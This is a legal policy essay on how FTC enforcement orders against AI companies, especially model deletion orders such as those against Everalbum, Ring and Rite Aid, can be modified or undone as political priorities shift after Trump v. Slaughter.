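# How durable enforcement remedies against AI systems are when political priorities change

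## How enforcement orders are made and who can change them

An enforcement order is a binding command to a named company or person, which a regulator obtains after alleging that they broke the law. Unlike a regulation, which applies to everyone in its field, an order applies only to its target and can go into far more detail about what the target must do. American regulators have used such orders to make companies destroy AI models, stop selling AI products and report on their own conduct for years. The officials who wrote an order often leave office well before it expires. What happens to it then depends on who issued it, which determines who may change it, and on whether the new officials want to enforce it.

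The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been the most important agency for AI enforcement so far. Its five commissioners police deceptive and anticompetitive business practices. Its AI cases mostly rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

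Some cases fit these tests easily. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its tool for spotting AI-written text as trained on a broad range of material, such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the model had been trained mainly on academic writing. It is much harder to decide whether selling a tool that customers might misuse is unfair, and commissioners have split on that question. Disputes over old AI orders tend to start from that kind of disagreement.

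The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department also settle cases by order, under their own statutes. Whichever agency brings the case, either that agency or a court issues the order.

### Administrative orders

An agency issues an administrative order itself. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the commissioners may issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. If the company contests the complaint, an administrative law judge inside the agency holds a trial and writes an initial decision, which either side can appeal to the full commission. A company that loses there can go to a federal court of appeals, and either side can then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

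The company can instead settle by signing an agreement in which it consents to a final order and gives up all right to judicial review. It can do this without admitting liability. The commission publishes the proposed order for comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final. If it does, the result is a consent order that no judge has reviewed.

Courts get involved only if the company disobeys a final order. Each violation exposes the company to a civil penalty, but the FTC has to sue to obtain it, and a federal district court sets the amount and may add injunctions. FTC administrative orders usually last 20 years. The one against the AI writing tool Rytr had a 20-year term, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

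Because the commission made the order, it can reopen the order and modify it or set it aside without a judge's permission. It set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, one year into the order's 20-year term.

A company that litigates and loses can end up more tightly bound than one that settles. If the court of appeals upholds the commission's order, the court also enters its own order enforcing it. A company that settles waives that review, so its order never gets a court's backing.

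### Consent decrees

The FTC can also skip its own process and sue in federal court, where Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask for a permanent injunction. If the two sides settle there, they write an agreed text and the judge enters it as the court's own judgment, which lawyers call a consent decree, stipulated order or stipulated judgment. Some agencies use "consent order" for both kinds of settlement, so the name alone doesn't show whether a judge signed it. In April 2026 the FTC and Maryland's attorney general obtained a stipulated order against Lindsay Automotive Group, a chain of car dealerships that they accused of advertising deceptively low prices. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee that month, describes the case.

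A company that breaches a consent decree is disobeying a court, so the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies. Normally, the agency has to bring the breach to the judge first. The judge must also approve changing or ending the decree, even when the agency and the company both want to end it.

Consent decrees have no standard length. The main ban in an FTC court settlement is often permanent, while the duties to keep records and report usually end after a fixed number of years. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), an overview for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a recent example. The FTC accused FBA Machine of guaranteeing income from online shops that ran on AI-powered software, and the proposed settlement would permanently bar the firm and its owner from selling business opportunities.

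An agency choosing between the two routes probably thinks more about money and speed than about how well the result will survive the next election. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not let the FTC recover money for consumers. To recover money for an ordinary Section 5 violation, the agency must finish an administrative case, wait for all appeals to end, and then sue under a separate provision. In that suit it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A quick administrative settlement looks attractive by comparison, even though the commission's next leaders can change the order.

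### What a settlement leaves unproven

Agencies have small staffs and long lists of targets, and a contested case can go through four levels of decision. Settling gets the agency a remedy sooner, removes the risk of losing, and can produce terms that a court might have refused to order. The company saves legal costs and avoids a finding that it broke the law, which matters if customers or investors are thinking of suing.

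The drawback of settling an FTC complaint with a consent order is that no judge, inside or outside the agency, finds the facts or rules on the legal theory. The order rests only on the commissioners' reason to believe that there was a violation. The lack of a ruling also limits the order's effect on other companies. The FTC explains that it can seek penalties from a company that was not part of a case if that company knowingly does what the commission has already held unlawful, but the holding must come from a litigated proceeding, not a consent order.

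Settling without a trial also makes an order easier to undo. Commissioners who disagree with the legal theory behind a consent order can drop it without contradicting any finding. They can accept every allegation in the old complaint and conclude that none of the alleged conduct was illegal, which is roughly what happened with the Rytr order. A trial record would not have stopped them from changing their minds, but they would have had more to explain.

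Settlement protects an order from being struck down on appeal, because the company gives up its right to appeal. The main danger to a consent order comes from inside the agency.

### What "durable" means

People who call a remedy durable may have any of three things in mind.

- **It stays in force.** Nobody has set the order aside, and nobody has ended its duties early.
- **Someone enforces it.** Officials check whether the company complies, and they go to court if it does not.
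- **Its effect lasts.** What the order changed in the world stays changed, whether or not the order still exists.

An order can be durable in one of these ways but not in another. The FTC says it monitors all its orders to ensure compliance, but penalties require a lawsuit that the agency must choose to bring. Officials who lose interest can leave an order unenforced without changing its text, and outsiders may not notice for years.

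An order's effects can also outlast the order. A model deletion order requires a company to destroy an AI model, usually because of how the company obtained the training data. If a later commission cancels the order after the company has complied, cancelling it does not restore the model. A company that only had to stop offering a service, as Rytr did, can offer it again as soon as the ban is lifted.

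### How new priorities reach an agency

A new president ordinarily changes the FTC's direction through appointments. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, no more than three of the five may come from one party, and the president picks the chair from among them. Until recently, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A new president therefore got a sympathetic chair at once and a sympathetic majority somewhat later, while a few commissioners from the other party remained.

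When Donald Trump began a second term in January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day. Lina Khan, the outgoing chair, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, which left two commissioners from each party. In March Trump fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the failings the statute lists as grounds for removal.

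Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Roosevelt for firing an FTC commissioner without cause. The Supreme Court then put the district court's ruling on hold and took Slaughter's case itself.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers, and it overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues on behalf of the United States. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he concluded, the president must be able to remove at will the people who exercise it. Justice Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters.

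This executive power includes both issuing consent orders and setting them aside. The president can now remove a commissioner for voting to keep an order that the White House wants set aside. Members of dozens of other commissions are likely in the same position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The report calls the *Slaughter* decision a powerful tool for a president who wants to impose policy priorities.

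Congress could still push back by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. The president's party normally holds a bare majority of seats, so under a supermajority rule a commission could drop an order only if at least one commissioner from the other party agreed. The same rule would make new orders just as hard to issue. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch doubted that Congress could take power away from these agencies without enough votes to override a veto.

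The Senate must also confirm commissioners. Godoy (2026), in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, reported on December 1 that the administration was hurrying to get nominees confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January. One nominee, Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection work, would be the third Republican on the commission. The law limits each party to three of the five seats but does not require a president to fill the other two.

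Presidents also give direct instructions. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan and told agencies to review, and where necessary suspend, revise or rescind, any actions taken under President Biden's AI order that conflicted with the new policy. The FTC brings its cases under the FTC Act, not Biden's order, so this instruction did not obviously apply to those cases.

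In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to check that investigations opened under Biden did not rest on legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. It also told the agency to review all its existing final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, "seek to modify or set ..." those that impose such a burden. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025), the review covered more than a dozen existing orders, decrees and injunctions.

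The administration gave no test for when a burden is undue. The word "seek" covers both administrative orders, which the FTC can change by a vote, and consent decrees and injunctions, which it must persuade a judge to change. The first order set aside under the plan, Rytr's, was administrative.

In the April 2026 testimony, the FTC told senators that it does not get to pick which laws it likes, and a few paragraphs later described itself as often the "tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities. Both can be true, because an agency that enforces every law can still choose which cases to bring and which old orders to defend.

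Priorities can also change without an election. According to DiResta, since the executive order the FTC has pulled back from cases about what AI products can do but kept bringing cases about false claims made in selling them. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed objectives. The proposal is consistent with the executive order's language about ideological bias, and it gives the agency a new reason to look inside AI products.

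By the autumn the FTC was investigating the largest AI companies. On September 30, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quoted no finding of harm but reported a senior official's description of an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers that AI labs' technology may pose to consumers. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and the probe had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

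These subpoenas are civil investigative demands, the only compulsory tool that the FTC's consumer protection staff may use to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The agency can use them to require written answers, documents and testimony. Each company received a 50-page demand covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

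Within ten months of setting aside its AI order against Rytr as a burden on innovation, the commission was running an inquiry that Anthropic has warned could force changes to how its models are designed. Anthropic had also told prospective investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. An administration's priorities can concern particular companies as well as whole policies. If the inquiries end in administrative settlements, the new orders will be as easy to reopen as Rytr's was, and reopening them may not require a new president.

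## What a model deletion order requires

Model deletion is the most drastic remedy the FTC has used against companies that build or use AI. It requires a company to delete its trained models as well as the data it had no right to use. FTC commissioners have called it algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, an older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over the profits of their wrongdoing. The name became awkward in 2021, when the Supreme Court cut back the FTC's power to seek disgorgement.

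The first such order dates from 2019. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article on remedies for algorithmic harm, Lee (2025) counts at least nine FTC settlements since then with similar terms. The agency's lawyers have mostly reused the same clause, with small changes that can matter a great deal to the company.

### The clause, step by step

A model deletion order first defines the tainted data, which is whatever the company collected or used unlawfully. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, covers "biometric information" from the app's users, including images of their faces. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) covers personal information that Edmodo, an online learning platform for schools, collected about children under 13 without consent from a parent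 or authorization from a school.

The company must also destroy the affected work product, the FTC's term for models or algorithms built from the tainted data. The Everalbum order defines this as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using the biometric information. The order sets no minimum for "in part", so Everalbum would have had to destroy a model trained on ten million photos even if only one came from an Ever user.

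The model clause also goes further than the data clauses next to it. Everalbum had to delete photos and videos only from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had to delete face embeddings, which are numerical representations of faces, only for users who had not consented to them within 90 days. The model clause has no exception for users who stayed or consented, so Everalbum could keep the photos and embeddings of a user who did both, but not a model it had already trained on the photos.

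The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) for Ring, Amazon's home security camera business, uses a narrower definition. It treats recordings as tainted only if Ring collected them before March 2018 and its employees or contractors reviewed and annotated them for research and development. It covers models that Ring has identified, or could reasonably identify, as products of that review. In CyberScoop's 2023 article *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center predicted that companies with poor records would end up deleting more than they otherwise would. The Ring order's wording could have the opposite effect, because it doesn't cover a model whose history nobody can reasonably trace.

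Deadlines are short. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos and 90 days to delete the embeddings and models. Edmodo had 60 days for the data and 90 for the models. Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm that received the first order, had ten days to delete everything, according to the FTC's *Final Order* in that case.

Companies may still keep material that another law or a court requires them to keep, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit. Everalbum and Edmodo had to describe anything they kept for that reason and name the legal duty. Unlike the others, Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", but its chief executive had to identify the model, certify under oath that deletion was infeasible and give a reasonable explanation.

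Once the company has finished the deletion, it confirms this to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Neither the Everalbum nor the Edmodo order requires an outside expert to check. The FTC can ask for more sworn reports, inspect records and interview staff, but someone at the agency has to decide to do so.

Orders vary widely in what they require companies to tell third parties. Cambridge Analytica had to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data, but its order did not require it to ask them to delete anything. The deletion clauses for Everalbum and Edmodo do not mention outside recipients. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to identify, inform and instruct every third party that had received its facial recognition data, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI Governance and Biometric Privacy*. An instruction from Rite Aid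 is weaker than a court order, though, because the FTC's orders bind the named company and people who act in concert with it, which would probably not include a business that merely received data years earlier.

### How the remedy spread

Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook data through an app, GSRApp, which told users that it collected no identifying information. According to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), the app gave the firm personal information on 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. The firm used the information to profile voters and target advertising.

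Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The FTC's staff asked the commissioners to decide the case without a trial, nobody opposed the request, and the commissioners found that the firm had broken the law. The order is unusual among deletion orders because it rests on findings rather than a settlement. It is still a weak precedent for the remedy itself, since nobody contested the commission's power to order the algorithms destroyed.

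Everalbum was the first company to agree to such a clause as part of a settlement. The FTC alleged that it had broken promises to use facial recognition only on the photos of people who turned the feature on and to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. In a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and complained that earlier commissioners had let violators keep technology that got much of its value from ill-gotten data. The order became final after a comment period that drew only three comments, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

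Joseph Simons, a Republican appointed by President Trump, chaired the commission when it issued the Cambridge Analytica order and when it accepted Everalbum's settlement in January 2021. A later Republican commission would therefore find it hard to argue that Democrats invented model deletion.

In 2022 the FTC used the model deletion clause for the first time in a case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. COPPA requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. The case was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo weight-management app accepted children as young as eight. The commissioners voted 5–0 to send the case to the Justice Department, so members of both parties supported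 it.

COPPA cases suit the FTC because the law specifies what consent a company needs and lets the agency seek civil penalties for a first violation. WW paid $1.5 million. Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, but the settlement suspended it based on the company's sworn financial statements, so the duties to delete data and models were among the few terms that affected Edmodo immediately.

The FTC did not ask for model deletion in every case about misused data. The same day it announced the Ring settlement, it announced one over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. That settlement required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and some voice and location data, and barred it from using that data to train its algorithms, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023). A later administration could lift the limit on training.

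| Case | Year | Conduct alleged | What had to be deleted | Who issued the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Took Facebook users' data through an app that denied collecting identifying information | The data, and any work product that came from it in whole or in part, including algorithms and equations | FTC, after an unopposed motion |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Broke promises about facial recognition and about deleting closed accounts | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, face embeddings made without consent, and models built with Ever users' biometric information | FTC (consent order) |
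| WW/Kurbo | 2022 | Collected children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent | Data that lacked parental consent, and models built with children's data | Federal court (consent decree) |
| Edmodo | 2023 | Collected children's data without valid consent, kept it too long and pushed its legal duties onto schools | Data that lacked consent or school authorization, and models built with such data | Federal court (consent decree) |
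| Ring | 2023 | Gave staff wide access to customers' videos and left accounts open to hackers | Annotated recordings and face embeddings from before March 2018, and identifiable models built from the annotated recordings, unless infeasible | Federal court (consent decree) |
| Rite Aid | 2024 | Used facial recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Images from the system, and data, models and algorithms derived from them | Federal court (consent decree) |
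| Avast | 2024 | Promised privacy while selling users' browsing data | Browsing data passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and products or algorithms that Jumpshot derived from it | FTC (consent order) |

The entries for Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, Edmodo and Ring follow the text of the orders. The WW/Kurbo entry relies on Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm newsletter that quotes the settlement. The Rite Aid entry relies on Lee's quotations from the court order, and the Avast entry relies on the FTC's announcement of its final order.

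Courts issued four of the seven orders, so the commission could reopen only the other three by its own vote. Under the Edmodo order, the court expressly keeps the power to modify it.

Avast, the last in the table, makes antivirus software. The FTC alleged that it sold detailed browsing records to more than 100 third parties through Jumpshot, which it shut down in January 2020, more than four years before the order. Subscription Insider's *FTC Finalizes Order Banning Avast from Selling Web Browsing Data* reported that the commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none, and that the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, did not take part. Trump made Ferguson chair seven months later. Neither Republican voted against the order, so their absence is weak evidence of their views on model deletion.

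### Rite Aid and deletion for harmful use

In the Rite Aid case, the FTC objected mainly to how the company used an AI system, not to how the data behind it was collected. According to the FTC's announcement, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Two outside companies helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor ones from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or monitor its mistakes afterwards.

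The system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes flagged a shopper as someone whose original offense had happened thousands of miles away, and false matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Employees acted on these alerts by following customers, searching them, ordering them out, calling the police and accusing them of theft, sometimes in front of their families.

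The FTC sued Rite Aid in federal court in Pennsylvania in December 2023 and filed an agreed settlement at the same time. Because Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, the deal needed approval from the bankruptcy court as well as the district court. The commission also had to reopen and add to a 2010 data security order against the company. The district court's order, dated February 26, 2024, bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photos and videos from the system, within 45 days according to HIPAA Journal, along with anything derived from them, including models.

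Lee argues that cases like this one have split model deletion into two remedies. Data-based deletion responds to a wrong in how a company made the model, usually the unlawful collection of training data. Use-based deletion responds to harm the model does in use, even if the company built it lawfully. In *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls*, a review of Lee's article for the online law journal Jotwell, Kaminski (2025) finds the distinction convincing and quotes Lee's description of "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics".

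The two remedies need different justifications. Data-based deletion follows the principle behind ordinary disgorgement, that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Use-based deletion is closer to a product recall. If there is a pattern of hazardous defects, a regulator can recall a toaster without showing that its maker behaved badly. Recalls also range from warning labels and minor repairs to production halts and refunds, so a regulator does not have to start with destruction.

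The Rite Aid order is an odd fit if deletion is meant to work like a recall. Rite Aid got its facial recognition technology from two outside vendors, according to the FTC's complaint. The order covers models derived from Rite Aid's images, and Lee notes that these may not include the model that made the false matches. If a vendor had trained that model on other data, the vendor could keep selling it to other stores. The five-year ban did more than the deletion to protect Rite Aid's customers.

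Lee makes a similar but broader criticism. She argues that because several companies usually contribute to an AI system, deletion often leaves the company at fault unaffected while hurting others who built on the same model. She accepts that deletion for harmful use could be justified where the offense is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks in many cases it will not be.

The deletion part of the Rite Aid order should outlast the company. By November 2025 Rite Aid was close to winning approval for a plan to liquidate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Nears Bankruptcy End Pending DOJ Settlement Details* (2025). The surveillance ban has little left to restrict without stores.

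### Whether the FTC has the power to order deletion

The FTC Act does not mention deleting models. When the commission issues its own order, it relies on its power to tell a company to cease and desist from an unlawful practice. When it goes to court under Section 13(b), it relies on the judge's power to grant an injunction. Either kind of order can restrict more than the exact conduct that broke the law, to prevent a repeat. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel (2022), lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, cite the power to impose these extra restrictions, known as "fencing-in" relief, as one reason the FTC can still pursue model deletion after *AMG Capital Management*.

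In *AMG*, the Supreme Court reversed a lower court's order under Section 13(b) that the payday lender Scott Tucker pay about $1.27 billion. The justices read the section as a way to stop ongoing or imminent violations. They also noted that Congress had attached conditions to recovering money under separate provisions, and that those conditions would mean little if the FTC could get the same money through Section 13(b).

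Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that model deletion survives *AMG*. As Kaminski recounts his argument, deletion is a forward-looking remedy that controls what a company does, while disgorgement is a backward-looking one that takes its money. He thinks the name "algorithmic disgorgement" is a mistake, and that this may help the FTC, because *AMG* does not apply to a remedy that isn't really disgorgement.

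He is right that deletion is not a payment, but the claim that it is forward-looking is harder to defend in every case. The claim holds up well for a model that can reveal private information from its training data or reproduce the images in it, since destroying the model prevents harm that would otherwise continue. It is much weaker for a model that leaks nothing and barely depends on the tainted data. The remaining argument for deleting such a model is that the company should not keep the benefit of what it did, which is the reasoning behind disgorgement. Chopra's phrase about forfeiting the fruits of deception would help a company make this point in court.

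Section 13(b) is also limited to cases where someone "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania held that a violation in the distant past is not enough. Rite Aid had stopped using its system in 2020, three years before the FTC sued in the same circuit. If the company had fought the case, it could have argued that there was no current violation for an injunction to stop. The FTC could have replied that Rite Aid was likely to start again, or that keeping the images and models was itself part of the violation. Because Rite Aid settled, the judge didn't have to decide between these arguments.

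*AMG* does not govern the orders the FTC issued itself, because those do not depend on Section 13(b), but they have a similar weakness. In *Heater v. FTC* (1974), another federal appeals court held that the commission could not use a cease-and-desist order to make a company refund past customers. A company could argue that destroying a model to undo past data collection is the same sort of backward-looking relief.

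Kaminski thinks both scholars give too little weight to some of the history. The FTC used model deletion more often after *AMG* took away its main way of getting money, and she suggests that commissioners such as Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter may have been building a replacement for that power. An opponent could cite this history to call deletion a way around the Supreme Court. The dates only partly support that argument, because the Cambridge Analytica order and the Everalbum settlement both came before the ruling.

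The settlements prove little about the agency's powers, because a company can agree to terms that a court might have refused. Ring, for example, paid $5.8 million without the FTC having to go through Section 19, the slow process for obtaining money that was still available after *AMG*. According to the order's opening paragraph, the two sides settled to spare the FTC that process.

When Kaminski wrote in September 2025, model deletion had barely come up in contested litigation. No judge had needed to decide whether Section 13(b) or the cease-and-desist power allows it over a company's objection, or how closely a model must depend on unlawful data to be subject to deletion. After the Everalbum settlement, Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether such an order destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only stops the company from using them. A company that refuses to settle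 could raise all three questions at once.

### How much bad data is too much

Wilf-Townsend's main objection to model deletion is that it can be disproportionate. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company that obtained any of the training data illegally loses the whole model, regardless of where the model's value comes from or what the public loses with it. The agency does not have to show that the illegal data made the model valuable.

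The objection is strongest for large language models, which are trained on so much text that the unlawful part might contribute almost nothing to what they can do. Wilf-Townsend concludes that for these models "neither the law nor the logic of disgorgement" would support deletion. The Everalbum order is much easier to defend on his terms if the photos that users gave the company contributed most of what its facial recognition could do. Chopra's defense of the order covered technology that gets "much" of its value from bad data, which is a narrower principle than the clause he was defending.

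Wilf-Townsend proposes a test in place of the rule. A court or agency would first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion would be appropriate. If not, deletion might still be justified after weighing the company's culpability, the relative hardships on each side, and whether a milder remedy would be enough. Milder remedies include further training to change the model's behavior, filtering its outputs, and "unlearning", which means trying to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch.

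Kaminski objects to the first step, determining how much of a model's value came from particular data. Privacy harms are hard to price, and a major attraction of model deletion is that it doesn't require pricing them. Determining the data's share of the value would bring the problem back in a new form and could undo some of the remedy's main benefits.

She has a point about the practical effect, because the company holds the training records and understands the model, so a test based on value would probably turn into a contest between experts that the FTC is badly placed to win. But her objection does not address the complaint that the current rule has no lower limit. One compromise would put the burden of proof on the company, which would lose the model unless it could show that the unlawful data contributed little. The FTC would then not have to value anything, and companies would have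 a reason to keep good records of where their data came from. Ring's infeasibility exception already works a little like this, since the company has to explain itself under oath to keep the model.

### Which weaknesses could justify reopening an order

The disproportion argument would be the easiest for a later administration to use. The AI Action Plan directed the FTC to look for orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and "no bad bytes" is almost a ready-made example. The FTC can reopen its own orders if the public interest requires it, even when the facts and the law have not changed. Commissioners could point to unlearning and filtering as less burdensome ways to protect the same people. They could also keep the order but replace "in whole or in part" with something like Ring's narrower wording.

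Orders to delete a model because of harmful use can be challenged with the same argument that ended Rytr's service ban, which was that the commissioners saw nothing illegal in offering a tool that customers might misuse. Commissioners who think that way will be suspicious of any order that blames a company for what its AI system does. The Rite Aid order is harder to challenge than Rytr's, though, because the complaint described real customers whom employees had searched and accused. It is also a court order, so the commission couldn't drop it by a vote.

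*AMG* would be a weak reason to reopen any of these orders. It came before the final court orders in the WW/Kurbo, Edmodo, Ring and Rite Aid cases, so it is not a later change in the law. The Cambridge Analytica order is older than the ruling, but the FTC issued it without relying on Section 13(b). The property question is also a weak reason, because the companies that settled agreed not to challenge the validity of their orders. Doubts about legal authority are more likely to discourage a future commission from seeking deletion in new cases than to lead it to reopen existing orders.

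Orders based on broken promises about data would be the hardest to criticize. Under its current leadership, the FTC still brings cases against companies that mislead customers, and a commission that reopened Everalbum's order would have to explain why a company should keep what it gained by misleading its users. Everalbum and Avast are the only businesses in the table that did not go bankrupt before their orders took effect and whose orders the FTC can change without a judge.

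A settlement with a large AI developer would be much more exposed to reversal. The argument that deletion is disproportionate would be strongest if the commission ordered a company to delete a major language model over a small amount of unlawful data, and under an administrative order the commissioners alone would decide whether to reverse the remedy. They would need to act before the deletion deadline, which is 90 days in most of these orders.

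## What remains to reverse after a model is deleted

An enforcement order can require a company to delete a model, which it can finish within weeks, and to keep records or stop using facial recognition for years. Cancelling the order lifts only the duties that remain.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted over many passes through the training data. If every copy is gone, the company can get an equivalent only by training again. It may lack the data for that, because deletion orders usually cover the unlawful data too. A government that regretted a fine could pay the money back, but it has no copy of a deleted model to return and can't make former users upload their photos again.

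### An order cancelled after 371 days

The FTC's order against Rytr, which banned a service, lasted 371 days. Suppose the commission had issued and cancelled a model deletion order on the same dates, with its usual deadlines. The table shows how much of each duty a company that met those deadlines would have completed. The ban and the duty to contact third parties come from the Rite Aid order, and the other terms come from the Everalbum order. The 60-day limit in the Rite Aid order is as HIPAA Journal reports it.

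| Duty | Deadline or length | Position on day 371 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete photos and videos of users who had left | 30 days | Finished 341 days earlier |
| Tell third parties to delete their copies | 60 days | Finished 311 days earlier |
| Delete models | 90 days | Finished 281 days earlier |
| File a sworn compliance report | 1 year | Filed 6 days earlier |
| Stop using facial recognition | 5 years | 20% served |
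| Create compliance records | 10 years | 10% served |
| Remain under the order | 20 years | 5% served |

The company would escape the remaining four years of the ban and 19 years of oversight, but its model would have been deleted nine months earlier. WW also had 90 days to delete Kurbo's models, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*.

Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the FTC set the Rytr order aside on December 22, 2025. The order dated from about five weeks before Trump took office. If it had required deletion within 90 days, the deadline would have passed in mid-March 2025. The new chair had no Republican majority for almost all of that time, so the deletion would have been hard to stop. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the next new president could remove opposing commissioners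 on the first day, and the remaining commissioners could vote to cancel an order before its deletion deadline.

A settlement is more vulnerable to political change before the order becomes final. The FTC announced its complaint against Everalbum in January 2021, the month Joe Biden took office. Under the agreement, the commission could still withdraw its acceptance after public comment, and the deletion deadlines would start only when it issued the final order. Biden's commission issued the final order, but commissioners who disliked model deletion could have dropped the deal before any deadline began.

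A model can also survive under the exception for evidence in a pending lawsuit. Everalbum had to destroy any model it kept for this reason within 30 days after the duty to preserve it ended. Lawsuits can last for years, and if the commission cancelled the order in the meantime, the company would no longer have to destroy the model and could keep a working copy.

All of this assumes that the company settles. A company that fights an order can ask for a pause while it appeals, and it has a good argument for one when complying would destroy something that winning the appeal could not restore. In a contested case, the deletion might not happen until after the next election.

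### What the company can keep or rebuild

Deletion removes a model but not the company's ability to build another. Engineers still know which designs worked, how to clean up face images and which training settings to use. The company normally keeps its computers, its customers and much of its code. The Everalbum order's phrase "models or algorithms" might cover some software the company had tuned on its users' photos, but it wouldn't cover general tools for training models. The second model should therefore be cheaper to build than the first, as long as the company can find lawful data.

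Everalbum's order left the company a lot of room to build new facial recognition models. It could train them on its users' photos if it told users, separately from its privacy policy, all the purposes for which it would use their biometric information, and got their express consent. The consent rule did not apply to products offered only outside the United States. It also applied only to biometric information collected from people who used the company's consumer software, so it did not cover photos licensed from someone else. Everalbum was already doing business as Paravision, which went on selling facial recognition.

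If a later commission cancelled this order, Paravision would benefit most from no longer having to follow the consent rule. Ending the ban on misleading people about their data would matter less, because the FTC Act already forbids deception. It would mainly remove the threat of civil penalties for breaking the ban.

Derived models are harder to deal with because a developer can train a new model to imitate an old one's outputs, a method called distillation, without training it on any of the original data. Everalbum could argue that an imitation trained on other photos is not affected work product, and the FTC could answer that the users' photos contributed to it indirectly. The order does not settle this, but a clause expressly covering models trained on a deleted model's outputs would.

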